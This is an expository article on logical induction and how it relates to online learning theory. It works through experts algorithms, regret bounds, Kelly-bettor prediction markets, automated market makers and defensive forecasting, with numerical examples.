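# Logical induction and online learning theory

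## Betting on unproved claims and learning from experts

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. They treat probabilities as prices in a betting market and look for prices from which no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit at limited risk. Online learning theory studies forecasters who predict a sequence one item at a time and must do nearly as well as the best of a given set of advisers, whatever the sequence. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) traces the theory to work by Blackwell, Hannan and others in the 1950s.

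Neither logical induction nor online learning theory relies on a statistical model of its data, and both require a reasoner to do well against many simple strategies. The extent of the similarity matters somewhat in practice. Regret, the central quantity of online learning, is also a standard measure in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act from rewards. If researchers can turn a guarantee about market prices into one about regret, those who study agents embedded in the environment they reason about can use a large body of existing analysis.

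### A doubtful digit of π

Someone betting on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, without having computed it, would sensibly put the chance at about one in ten. The digit follows from the definition of π, so anyone with enough time could work it out, whereas no amount of thinking would reveal how an unseen coin toss landed. Doubt about an answer that known axioms or a known program already fix, but that nobody has worked out yet, is called logical uncertainty. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a program that reads another program's source code and needs some graded confidence about what the other will do before any proof is available.

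Ordinary probability theory does not allow a probability of one in ten for the claim that the digit is a 7. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, the claim is a theorem of arithmetic. Every statement implies a theorem, so 1+1=2 implies the claim, and the claim must be at least as probable as 1+1=2, which is certain. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument makes the denial certain and gives the claim probability zero. Garrabrant and colleagues date the recognition of this problem at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

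One could relax the rule until someone proves that A implies B. That is harmless enough, but it doesn't answer the original question of which probability to assign before the proof.

The usual argument for obeying the rules of probability does not help either. The argument is that people whose odds break the rules are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses them money however things turn out, so rational people obey the rules. But suppose someone sells tickets at 10 cents that pay $1 if the digit is a 7. A bookie who has computed the digit and found a 7 can buy the tickets and make 90 cents on each without risk. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the other party lacks. To be safe from every possible bookie, a person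 would therefore have to know all logical consequences. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require safety only from bookies whose betting strategy a reasonably fast program can produce.

### The logical induction criterion

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, … the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence of a formal language, and must buy and sell shares at those prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A market is a computable sequence of these daily price lists.

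A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The process is like a public database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. A good pricing method gives theorems high prices before their proofs reach the database.

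A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true and false to all sentences that respects Boolean logic and makes everything in the database Dₙ true. This standard is deliberately weak so that a computer can check it for any finite set of sentences by working through truth tables. Boolean logic treats "1+1=2" as a single unit, so some plausible worlds make it false until it appears in the database. Once the database contains "φ or ψ", no plausible world makes both φ and ψ false, but plausible worlds may continue to disagree about φ for ever.

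A trader is a strategy that each day outputs buy and sell orders as a function of the prices so far. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" costs 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net cost of $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. In a world where 1+1=2 and Goldbach's conjecture holds, the holdings are worth $3, a gain of 53 cents. If 1+1=2 and the conjecture fails, the gain is $1.53. In a world where 1+1=2 is false, the trader could lose as much as $6.47, and this possible loss counts in evaluating the trader for as long as such a world stays plausible.

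The traders that matter here must meet two conditions. They must be efficient, meaning that they produce their orders for day n in time polynomial in n, so they may compute for longer each day. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Continuity is required because of sentences like one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A discontinuous trader could buy this sentence below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or more, and so trade at every price. If a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

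Now add up a trader's cash and shares after n days, and value the total in every world that is plausible on day n. Do this for all n and collect the results in one set:

{ value of all trades up to day n in world W : n = 1, 2, 3, …, W plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, which means the trader can lose at most a fixed amount but can gain without limit.

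The simplest case is a market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents. A trader buys one share a day, and the sentence enters the database on day 100. On day 99, all 99 shares are still worthless in some plausible world, which puts the trader down $49.50 there. From day 100 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 50 cents for each day of trading. That gain is $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000, and it grows without limit while the possible loss never exceeds $49.50, so the trader exploits the market.

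If the trader makes the same purchases with a sentence that the database never settles instead of "1+1=2", it does not exploit the market, because its possible losses grow without bound along with its possible gains. After n days, its shares are worth 50n cents more than they cost in some plausible worlds and 50n cents less in others. Traders can still profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all, and "φ or ψ" then appears in the database. At least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10, even if neither sentence is ever proved. A trader can exploit a market that keeps offering those prices.

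A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, with an algorithm that sets each day's prices in anticipation of the trades.

Garrabrant and colleagues also apply the criterion to a list of claims that particular digits of π are 7s, where the digits are further and further out and nobody can compute them in time. They prove that a logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n approaches 10 cents, which corresponds to a probability of one in ten. The proof assumes that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market prices, picks out an infinite part of the list where the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten. This assumption is very plausible but, as far as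 anyone knows, unproved.

### Prediction with expert advice

Online learning theory starts from a repeated game. In each round, a forecaster receives the predictions of N experts, makes its own prediction, and then learns the true outcome. An expert is a prediction rule used for comparison, and it needs no actual expertise. For a sequence of zeros and ones, *Intro to Online Learning / Weighted Majority* (Bagnell and Swamy, 2025) lists four experts: always predict 0, always predict 1, repeat the last outcome, and alternate between 0 and 1.

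A loss function scores each prediction. When each prediction is simply 0 or 1, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. When the forecaster gives a probability p that the outcome y will be 1, two common choices are squared loss, which is (p − y)², and log loss, which is −ln p if the outcome is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. A forecast of 0.9 has a squared loss of 0.01 if the outcome is 1 and 0.81 if it is 0. The corresponding log losses are about 0.11 and 2.30. If a forecaster gives probability zero to something that then happens, the squared loss is 1 but the log loss is infinite. The sum of the log losses over all rounds is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes.

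Regret after T rounds is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best expert in hindsight:

R(T) = (loss of forecaster over T rounds) − min over i of (loss of expert i over T rounds)

A forecaster is no-regret, or Hannan consistent, if its average regret R(T)/T goes to zero whatever the outcomes, even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses them to make it do badly.

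The simplest result assumes that one expert never errs, but the forecaster doesn't know which. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistake so far. Each time the forecaster is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were wrong too, and they drop out. With 1,000 experts, at most 500 remain after the first mistake, 250 after the second, and 1 after the ninth. That last one is the perfect expert, so a tenth mistake cannot happen. In general, with N experts, the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes, however long the sequence.

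If no expert is perfect, elimination is too harsh. The weighted majority algorithm gives each expert a weight of 1, follows the side with more total weight, and halves the weight of every expert that errs. When the forecaster is wrong, experts with at least half of the total weight were wrong, and they lose half of what they had, so the total falls to three quarters of its size or less. After m mistakes by the forecaster the total is at most N × (3/4)ᵐ. Meanwhile the best expert, with m* mistakes, still has weight (1/2)^m*, which cannot exceed the total. Taking logarithms of

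(1/2)^m* ≤ N × (3/4)ᵐ

gives m ≤ (m* + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3), or roughly 2.41 × (m* + log₂ N). With 1,000 experts of which the best errs 20 times, the forecaster errs at most 72 times.

This is a good guarantee, but it is not no-regret, because the factor of 2.41 does not shrink as the rounds go by. A better voting rule would not fix this. If a forecaster uses a fixed rule to announce 0 or 1 rather than a probability, an opponent can always pick the other outcome. Bagnell and Swamy show this for the method of copying whichever expert has the best record so far. When the only experts are "always 0" and "always 1", the opponent can make this method wrong in all of 100 rounds, while each expert is wrong in 50.

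The remedy is to average, or to draw an expert at random according to the weights. Let expert i have weight exp(−η Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is its total loss so far and η is a positive number that sets how quickly bad experts lose influence, and let the forecast be the weighted mean of the experts' forecasts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that for any loss that lies between 0 and 1 and is convex in the forecast,

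R(T) ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The proof again follows the total weight, which starts at N and ends no lower than the best expert's weight. An inequality due to Hoeffding implies that each round multiplies the total by at most exp(−η × (forecaster's loss) + η²/8). Comparing the initial and final totals gives the bound. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the bound √((T/2) ln N), which is of order √(T ln N), and no method improves on that order for losses in general. This choice of η depends on T, so T must be known in advance, but some versions of the method avoid this requirement.

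With 1,000 experts, the regret is at most 186 over 10,000 rounds, or less than 0.02 a round, and at most about 1,860 over a million rounds, or less than 0.002 a round. Increasing the number of experts from a thousand to a million multiplies the bound by only 1.41. The theorem applies to squared loss, but log loss has no upper limit and needs separate treatment.

Regret is measured on the outcomes that actually occurred. Bagnell and Swamy warn that this matters for investors who treat stocks as experts, because a large purchase moves the price. An investor who traded differently would have faced a different sequence of prices, and low regret on one sequence does not guarantee low regret on the other.

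So far the forecaster has seen each outcome, so it could score every expert, including those it didn't follow. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler who pulls one lever doesn't learn what the other machines would have paid. Similarly, a doctor who gives a patient one of two drugs doesn't see how the patient would have responded to the other. The weight update above can't be used unchanged, because it needs the losses of experts whose advice the learner didn't take. The learner also has to try actions that look inferior in some rounds to find out whether they are.

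### Three differences between the theories

In the experts game, the learner sees the outcome at the end of each round, and every change of weight depends on it. A mathematical claim may take much longer to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a sequence of theorems in which the first takes 1 day to prove, the second 10, and the third 100. Claims that the axioms do not settle never get an answer. The definition of exploitation allows for such delayed or missing answers because it values a trader's holdings in all plausible worlds, without waiting for the claims to be settled.

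The delay makes comparisons in hindsight misleading. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All sentences within a block make the same claim, that a certain very remote digit of π is even. A sensible reasoner gives each of them 50%, and a logical inductor learns to do so if the digits are as hard to predict as they seem. If a long block turns out true, it makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the expert "always true" has an average squared loss of at most about 0.1, against 0.25 for the reasoner who stayed at 50%. The reasoner's regret is then at least roughly 0.15 a round, and this recurs at the end of every long true block. Prompt answers would have let the reasoner learn the value of the whole block from its first sentence, but no reasonable method could have known it with late answers, so a large regret here is not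 a sign of bad reasoning.

The theorem assumes finitely many experts, but the criterion covers every efficient trader, and there are infinitely many. With infinitely many experts, a bound that contains ln N is infinite and guarantees nothing. The halving argument still works for an infinite list of experts, one of them perfect, if the experts start with unequal weights. The forecaster gives expert i a starting weight of 2⁻ⁱ, so that the weights sum to 1, makes the prediction backed by the most weight, and removes every expert that errs. Each mistake by the forecaster removes at least half of the remaining weight. If expert i is perfect, its weight is never removed, so the forecaster makes at most i mistakes. This bound is finite for each expert but grows with i, so no single bound covers the whole list. Similarly, the criterion implies that a trader with limited losses also has limited gains,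 but the limit depends on the trader, if only because doubling all its orders doubles its profit.

Finally, the criterion limits profit, while regret compares losses. An expert must state a forecast in every round, and its score depends on all of them. A trader may stay out of the market for a year, bet once, and combine sentences in a single order, such as buying φ and ψ together. In *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, Svozil (2026) separates claims about profit from claims about regret in ordinary price series. He constructs, for any deterministic program that outputs exact positions, a computable sequence of prices on which every position it takes loses money. For example, if a program holds one share for a day, shorts one share the next day, and then stops, the price sequence is 100, 90, 99, and the program loses 19. So no such program can guarantee a profit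 on every price series. It can still lose money and have small regret relative to a benchmark that loses about as much.

Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that their guarantees, including the limit on profit, hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how soon. They prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days, for instance by setting them all to zero, leaves it a logical inductor. The bound for experts rules this out. After 1,000 rounds with 1,000 experts, it permits a regret of at most 59, while a forecaster who had been wrong every time would have a regret of 1,000 if one expert had been right every time. The no-regret property alone would allow even that, since 1,000 divided by T goes to zero as T grows. In this respect, the logical induction criterion is more like the no-regret property than the √(T ln N) bound.

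## A betting market that is exactly an experts algorithm

In one kind of betting market, a trader's profit determines the market's regret relative to that trader. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a prediction market where people trade the same kind of $1 shares, but in ordinary events instead of sentences. It treats the price as a forecast and proves that its total log loss is never much higher than the best trader's. Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as extending this idea to a market in all the sentences of a formal language.

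### How a Kelly bettor sizes a bet

Suppose a bettor thinks that an event has probability 0.6 and can buy shares in it at 50 cents. Each dollar staked brings an expected profit of 20 cents, so staking everything maximises expected wealth. But a bettor who does this ten times in a row goes broke unless all ten bets win, which has a probability of about 0.6%. A small fixed stake avoids ruin, but it doesn't grow as the bettor gets richer.

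The Kelly criterion, which J. L. Kelly proposed in 1956, is to choose the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Wealth after many bets is a product of growth factors, so its logarithm is a sum, and the rule maximises the expected value of each term. In the example, a Kelly bettor stakes 20% of current wealth each time, for long-run growth of about 2% a bet. Over an endless series of bets, a Kelly bettor will with probability 1 become richer than an otherwise identical bettor who sizes bets differently.

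The general formula takes a little algebra. Let m be the market price, p the bettor's probability and w the bettor's wealth. Buying q shares leaves the bettor with w + (1 − m)q if the event happens and w − mq if it doesn't. A negative q means selling shares, which is a bet against the event. The expected logarithm of wealth is

p ln(w + (1 − m)q) + (1 − p) ln(w − mq),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

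q = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m)).

The bettor buys if p is above the price, sells if it is below, and does not bet if they are equal. A buyer stakes mq, which is a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of wealth.

### The price is an average of beliefs

Now suppose several traders bet this way, and wᵢ is trader i's share of their total wealth. An auctioneer, who makes no profit or loss, looks for the price at which buy and sell orders balance. Beygelzimer and colleagues assume the traders are price takers, meaning they ignore the effect of their own orders on the price.

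Orders balance when the quantities qᵢ sum to zero. The factor m(1 − m) is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves the condition that the sum of wᵢ(pᵢ − m) is zero. Since the shares sum to 1, this means that

m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N.

The price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Take two traders, Ada and Ben, who have $60 each. Ada gives an event probability 0.8 and Ben gives it 0.4, so the price is 60 cents. Under her formula, Ada stakes half of her money, and her $30 buys 50 shares. Ben stakes a third of his, and his $20 buys 50 shares in the opposite outcome at 40 cents each. The winner will collect the combined $50. If the event happens, Ada ends up with $80 and Ben with $40, which are 2/3 and 1/3 of the total wealth. If both keep the same beliefs for the next event, the price will still move toward Ada's probability, to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4,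 or about 67 cents.

### Wealth follows Bayes' rule

Substituting the Kelly quantity into the bettor's final wealth gives a simple update. Trader i's new share is

wᵢ × pᵢ/m if the event happens, and wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it doesn't.

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence. We can treat wᵢ as the prior probability that trader i's forecasts are right. The event has probability pᵢ under that hypothesis and probability m averaged over all the hypotheses. Trader i's new share of wealth is then the revised probability of the hypothesis.

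The update is also the exponential weights method from online learning. Under log loss, multiplying a trader's share by the probability the trader gave to the actual outcome is the same as multiplying it by exp(−loss). Dividing by m, or by 1 − m, only rescales the shares so that they sum to 1. Wu and Szpankowski (2024) point out in *Online Learning under Logarithmic Loss* that forecasting with Bayes' rule is exponential weighting with the learning rate η set to 1. In the Kelly market, the traders are the experts, their wealth is their weight, and the price is the weighted mean forecast.

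Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 traders with equal starting wealth. Each trader had a fixed belief, drawn at random between 0 and 1, about the probability of a repeated event. The true probability was 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the fraction of past rounds in which the event had happened. After 15 rounds, in which the event happened 10 times, traders with beliefs near 2/3 were the richest. The whole distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives after the same 15 rounds, starting with all frequencies equally likely.

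### The regret bound and its proof

Let L be the total log loss of the market price over T rounds, and let Lᵢ be the total log loss of trader i's own forecasts. In each round, trader i's share of the wealth is multiplied by the probability that trader i gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the market gave to it. Over all rounds, the first kind of probability multiplies up to exp(−Lᵢ) and the second kind to exp(−L). If wᵢ is the starting share, then after T rounds

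share of trader i = wᵢ × exp(L − Lᵢ).

No trader can own more than everything, so the right-hand side is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ).

The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, and it allows the traders to change their forecasts from round to round in any way.

The equation before the last step gives the market's exact regret relative to a trader, which is the logarithm of the factor by which that trader's share of the money has grown. In the example, suppose the event happens twice. The market gave the two outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.667, for a log loss of 0.92, while Ada gave them 0.8 each, for a log loss of 0.45. The market's regret is therefore 0.47. This equals ln 1.6, because Ada's share has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, a factor of 1.6. The bound is ln 2, or 0.69, which the market would reach only if Ada owned all the money. If the event then fails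 to happen in the third round, Ada's share drops to 0.57 and the regret to 0.13.

With 1,000 traders of equal wealth, the regret is at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, however many rounds there are. The general bound of 186 over 10,000 rounds is larger because its proof allows an error of η²/8 in every round. For log loss with η = 1, the total weight shrinks in each round by a factor of exactly exp(−loss), so no error accumulates.

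Other losses share this advantage with log loss. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, prove a regret bound of (ln N)/α for any loss ℓ such that exp(−αℓ) is a concave function of the forecast. Log loss satisfies the condition with α = 1. The Brier loss, which for a yes-or-no event is twice the squared loss, satisfies it with α = 1/4, so the regret in squared loss is at most 2 ln N, or about 14 with 1,000 experts. This bound is for a weighting method, though, and Beygelzimer and colleagues leave open whether a market of Kelly bettors could be designed to have small regret in squared loss.

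The proof requires only that the traders' starting shares sum to 1, so it also works for an infinite list of traders. If trader i starts with a share of 2⁻ⁱ, the market's regret relative to trader i is at most i × ln 2, which is about 693 for the thousandth trader. The halving argument used unequal starting weights in the same way, but it required a perfect expert.

### Traders who bet differently

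The proof does not require every trader to follow the Kelly rule. It uses only trader i's betting rule and the fact that no other trader's wealth falls below zero, so the bound holds relative to any Kelly bettor, even if other traders bet differently. This also makes Kelly bettors useful traders to consider inside a logical inductor. The market has no such guarantee relative to a good forecaster who bets badly. A trader who stakes everything in every round is bankrupt after the first mistake, and their later forecasts have no effect on the price, however good they are. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that prediction markets might offer Kelly betting as an explicit option.

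Many gamblers find the full Kelly stake too volatile and bet only a fraction λ of it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as betting the full Kelly stake with a belief of λp + (1 − λ)m, which moves the gambler's own probability p toward the market price m. Partly deferring to the market in this way is often wise. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

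Caution slows the market down. The bound applies directly to the blended belief, and because log loss is convex, the regret relative to the trader's original belief is at most ln(1/wᵢ)/λ. For traders who bet a fifth of the Kelly stake, this is five times the earlier bound. In a simulation with λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled. It behaved like a frequency count in which each round's weight shrinks by about 4% with every later round.

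A trader who doesn't know how much to trust their own forecasts can choose λ with an experts algorithm that has two experts, the trader's own forecast and the market price. If each starts with half the weight, the regret relative to the price is at most ln 2, so the trader never loses more than half of their starting wealth.

### Market makers as no-regret learners

The Kelly market needs traders on both sides of every bet. Many prediction markets instead use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and accepts every order. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) shows that a large class of these programs are also experts algorithms. Unlike in the Kelly market, the experts correspond to the possible outcomes of an event, and the traders' orders correspond to losses.

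Suppose that exactly one of N outcomes will happen, and let qᵢ be the number of shares in outcome i that the market maker has sold so far. The market maker has a cost function C, and it charges C(q′) − C(q) for an order that changes the holdings from q to q′. The price of outcome i is the rate at which C rises with qᵢ. In the best-known design, Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule,

C(q) = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(q_N/b)),

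price of i = exp(qᵢ/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(q_N/b)).

The number b sets how many shares it takes to move the price. With two outcomes and b = 100, both prices start at 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 shares in the first outcome pays $28.09 and raises its price to 62 cents. The market maker may have to pay the winners more than it collected, but its loss is at most b ln N, or $69.31 here.

Chen and Vaughan get an experts algorithm by assigning one expert to each outcome and simulating the market. Whenever expert i has a loss of ℓ, a simulated trader sells εℓ shares in outcome i to the market maker, where ε is a small number, and the price of i falls. The prices are never negative and always sum to 1, so they can serve as the experts' weights in the next round. Under Hanson's rule, an expert with total loss Lᵢ gets a weight proportional to exp(−εLᵢ/b), which is exponential weights with η =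 ε/b.

The limit on the market maker's loss then limits the regret. In each round, the market maker buys εℓ shares of every outcome at a price equal to that expert's weight, so over all rounds it spends about ε times the algorithm's total loss. If outcome i wins, the shares it holds in i pay back εLᵢ. Its net loss is therefore about ε times the regret relative to expert i, and this cannot exceed the worst-case loss B. The word "about" is needed because prices move while an order is being filled. If φ measures how fast they can move, the resulting error is at most ε²φ/2 a round, and

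R(T) ≤ B/ε + εφT/2.

The best choice of ε makes this √(2BφT). For Hanson's rule, B is b ln N and φ is 2/b, so b cancels and the bound is 2√(T ln N). With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is 526. The direct proof gave 186, so the bound derived through the market is larger by a constant factor but grows at the same rate.

Both B and φ matter for anyone designing a market. Prices that barely react to orders expose the market maker to large losses, whereas prices that react violently give an unstable algorithm, like the method of copying whichever expert is ahead. Chen and Vaughan prove that every market maker with a convex cost function strikes this balance in the same way as a known family of algorithms, called Follow the Regularized Leader. These algorithms choose the weights that minimise

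w₁L₁ + … + w_N L_N + (1/ε) × penalty(w),

where the penalty discourages putting all the weight on a few experts. Hanson's rule corresponds to a penalty based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. A market maker built on the quadratic scoring rule corresponds to a penalty on the squares of the weights, and the regret bound is then N√T. That bound is much weaker when there are many experts. With 1,000 of them, it says nothing until after a million rounds, since the regret over T rounds can't exceed T anyway.

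These theorems assume nothing about what the traders believe or how they choose their orders, so they cannot show that the prices are accurate. Chen and Vaughan suggest that the correspondence helps explain why such markets forecast well, since each trade acts as training data. But training data can be bad, and accurate prices still depend on informed traders. The Kelly result is closer to what logical induction needs because it compares the price with the traders' own forecasts.

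### What mathematical claims do not supply

The Kelly market settles each event before the next one opens, so the winners can use their winnings in the next bet. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben, with $60 each, bet on a conjecture that nobody will settle for years. The next day they bet on a second conjecture, again giving it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. Ada has $30 in cash left and Ben has $40. If both apply the Kelly rule to their cash, the price is (30 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4)/70, or 0.57, down from 0.60, although nobody has learned anything. As more unsettled conjectures arrive, Ada's cash runs down faster than Ben's and the price drifts toward 0.4. Bayes' rule would have kept the price at 0.60. The proof of the regret bound also fails, because wealth no longer reflects how well each bettor has forecast.

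The Kelly market also takes one yes-or-no event at a time and requires a probability for it from every trader. Much mathematical knowledge doesn't come in that form. Someone may know that two sentences must have the same truth value without knowing what it is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader who compares the prices of a sentence φ and its double negation, "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by some amount δ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of the double negation. If φ is more expensive, the trader does the reverse. At prices of 50 and 60 cents, this means trading a tenth of a share each way for a sure gain of one cent. The Kelly formula cannot produce this pair of orders, because it requires a probability p for φ and the trader has none.

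Without such traders, a Kelly market cannot correct inconsistent beliefs. If every trader gives φ and its double negation the same probability, so does the weighted average. If the traders give them different probabilities, the prices will usually differ too, and nobody in the market can profit directly from the gap. Logical induction admits traders who can profit from it, so the clearing price is no longer a simple average of beliefs, and the algorithm has to find it as a fixed point.

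## Setting forecasts so that no bet pays

The price in a Kelly market is an average of the traders' own probabilities. A forecaster can instead work out how a gambler would bet at each possible price and choose a price where that bet cannot win. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) introduced this method, which gives forecasts with small errors and small regret without any knowledge of what will happen. Logical induction uses the same idea to set prices for many sentences at once.

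### One gambler and one event

In each round, a gambler announces a stake S(p) for every forecast p from 0 to 1. The forecaster then picks p, and the outcome y turns out to be 1 or 0. The stake is a number of $1 shares at price p, so the gambler gains

S(p) × (y − p).

As in the Kelly market, a negative stake is a bet against the event. Vovk and colleagues prove that if S is continuous, the forecaster can choose p so that the gambler gains nothing, whatever the outcome.

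If S(1) is zero or positive, the forecaster picks 1, so any shares the gambler buys cost a full dollar and can never be worth more. If S(0) is zero or negative, the forecaster picks 0, so the gambler gives away any shares he sells. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Since S is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees a point between 0 and 1 where S is zero. The forecaster picks such a point, and the gambler makes no bet.

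Suppose one gambler buys 10 × (0.7 − p) shares and another buys 20 × (0.4 − p). Their combined stake is 15 − 30p, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price the first gambler buys two shares and the second sells two. One may win money from the other, but together they gain nothing. A forecaster who faces finitely many gamblers can add up their stakes and treat the sum as one gambler's stake, since a sum of finitely many continuous functions is continuous. To find a price where the combined stake is zero, the forecaster checks its sign at the midpoint of the interval, keeps the half that must contain a zero, and repeats. Ten halvings locate the price to within about a thousandth.

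Denying a gambler profit matters because betting tests forecasts. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, a gambler who starts with $1 and never risks going into debt has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. A gambler who gets that rich has strong evidence against the forecasts. Conversely, for any event with a small probability under the forecasts, some betting strategy makes a lot of money if the event happens. Vovk and colleagues use this to convert laws of probability into forecasting methods. They take a strategy that would make a gambler rich if the law failed and choose forecasts against which the strategy never gains.

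### The square-root bound

The simplest test compares the total of the forecasts with the number of events that happened. The stake is the sum of past errors y − p, which doesn't depend on the new forecast. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that the forecaster responds by forecasting 0 first and then repeating the previous outcome each time. The totals never differ by more than 1, so the forecaster passes the test almost perfectly, even though repeating the last outcome is a poor way to forecast.

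Better forecasts need more demanding tests. Let Φ(p) be a list of continuous functions of the forecast, called features, and keep a running total of the errors weighted by each feature:

V(T) = (y₁ − p₁)Φ(p₁) + … + (y_T − p_T)Φ(p_T).

This error vector has one coordinate for each feature. In round t, the gambler's stake is the inner product of Φ(p) with the error vector so far:

S(p) = Φ(p) · V(t − 1).

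The gambler thus bets that past errors will continue. Expanding the square gives the new squared length of the error vector:

|V(t)|² = |V(t − 1)|² + 2(y − p)S(p) + (y − p)²|Φ(p)|².

The middle term on the right is twice the gambler's gain, so the defensive choice of p makes it zero or negative. The last term is at most M², where M is the greatest length that Φ(p) can have. The squared length therefore grows by at most M² a round, and after T rounds

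|V(T)| ≤ M√T.

The average error per round, weighted by any of the features, is then at most M/√T. The proof makes no assumption about the outcomes.

As an example, take two features, the constant 1 and the forecast p. The table shows three rounds with outcomes 1, 0, 1. The first stake is zero at every forecast, so the forecaster may start with any forecast, here 0.5.

| Round | Stake S(p) | Forecast | Outcome | Error vector afterwards | Squared length |
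|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.5 + 0.25p | 1 | 0 | (−0.5, −0.75) | 0.81 |
| 3 | −0.5 − 0.75p | 0 | 1 | (0.5, −0.75) | 0.81 |

In the fourth round the stake is 0.5 − 0.75p, which is zero at p = 2/3. With that forecast, the squared length rises to 0.97 if the event happens and to 1.45 if it doesn't. The bound on the squared length grows by 2 each round, so it is 8 after this one. After 10,000 rounds the length is at most 141, so the average forecast differs from the frequency of the event by at most 0.014.

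With suitable features, the bound covers calibration, which means that among events given a probability near p, a fraction near p happen. A feature that equals 1 at p = 0.3 and falls continuously to 0 on both sides tracks the errors of forecasts near 30%. If events happen more often than these forecasts predict, the gambler bets on the event whenever the forecast is near 30% again. Perdomo and Recht describe how to run the method with infinitely many features by evaluating one formula for each past round. For every weighting that changes gradually with the forecast, the total weighted error still grows no faster than a constant times √T.

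Vovk and colleagues tested a version of defensive forecasting with narrow bell-shaped features on simulated data. On 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which stays close to the frequency of ones so far. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The defensive forecasts fell fairly quickly once the zeros began. When the ones began, the forecasts rose toward 1 but stayed around 0.5 for a while on the way.

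A calibrated forecaster may still be of little use. If it rains on half of all days, someone who always says 50% is calibrated, even if on most mornings they could tell whether it would rain by looking at the sky. To use this information, we can let the features depend on it as well as on the forecast. The gambler then also looks for errors on cloudy days, for example, and the same proof applies.

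### A sentence about its own price

Suppose it rains on exactly the days when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast below 50% is then too low by more than 50 percentage points, and every other forecast is too high by at least 50. The statistician A. P. Dawid used this example to show that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence. A gambler who buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more makes at least 50 cents a day. No forecast can prevent this profit, because the gambler's stake jumps from 1 to −1 at 50 cents without passing through zero.

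A market is in the same position with the earlier sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If the gambler's stake must vary continuously with the price, the gambler might buy one share at any price up to 49.9 cents, sell one at any price from 50.1 cents up, and change the stake linearly in between. The stake is then zero at 50 cents, so the market can post that price. The sentence is false at that price, but the gambler holds no shares and makes nothing.

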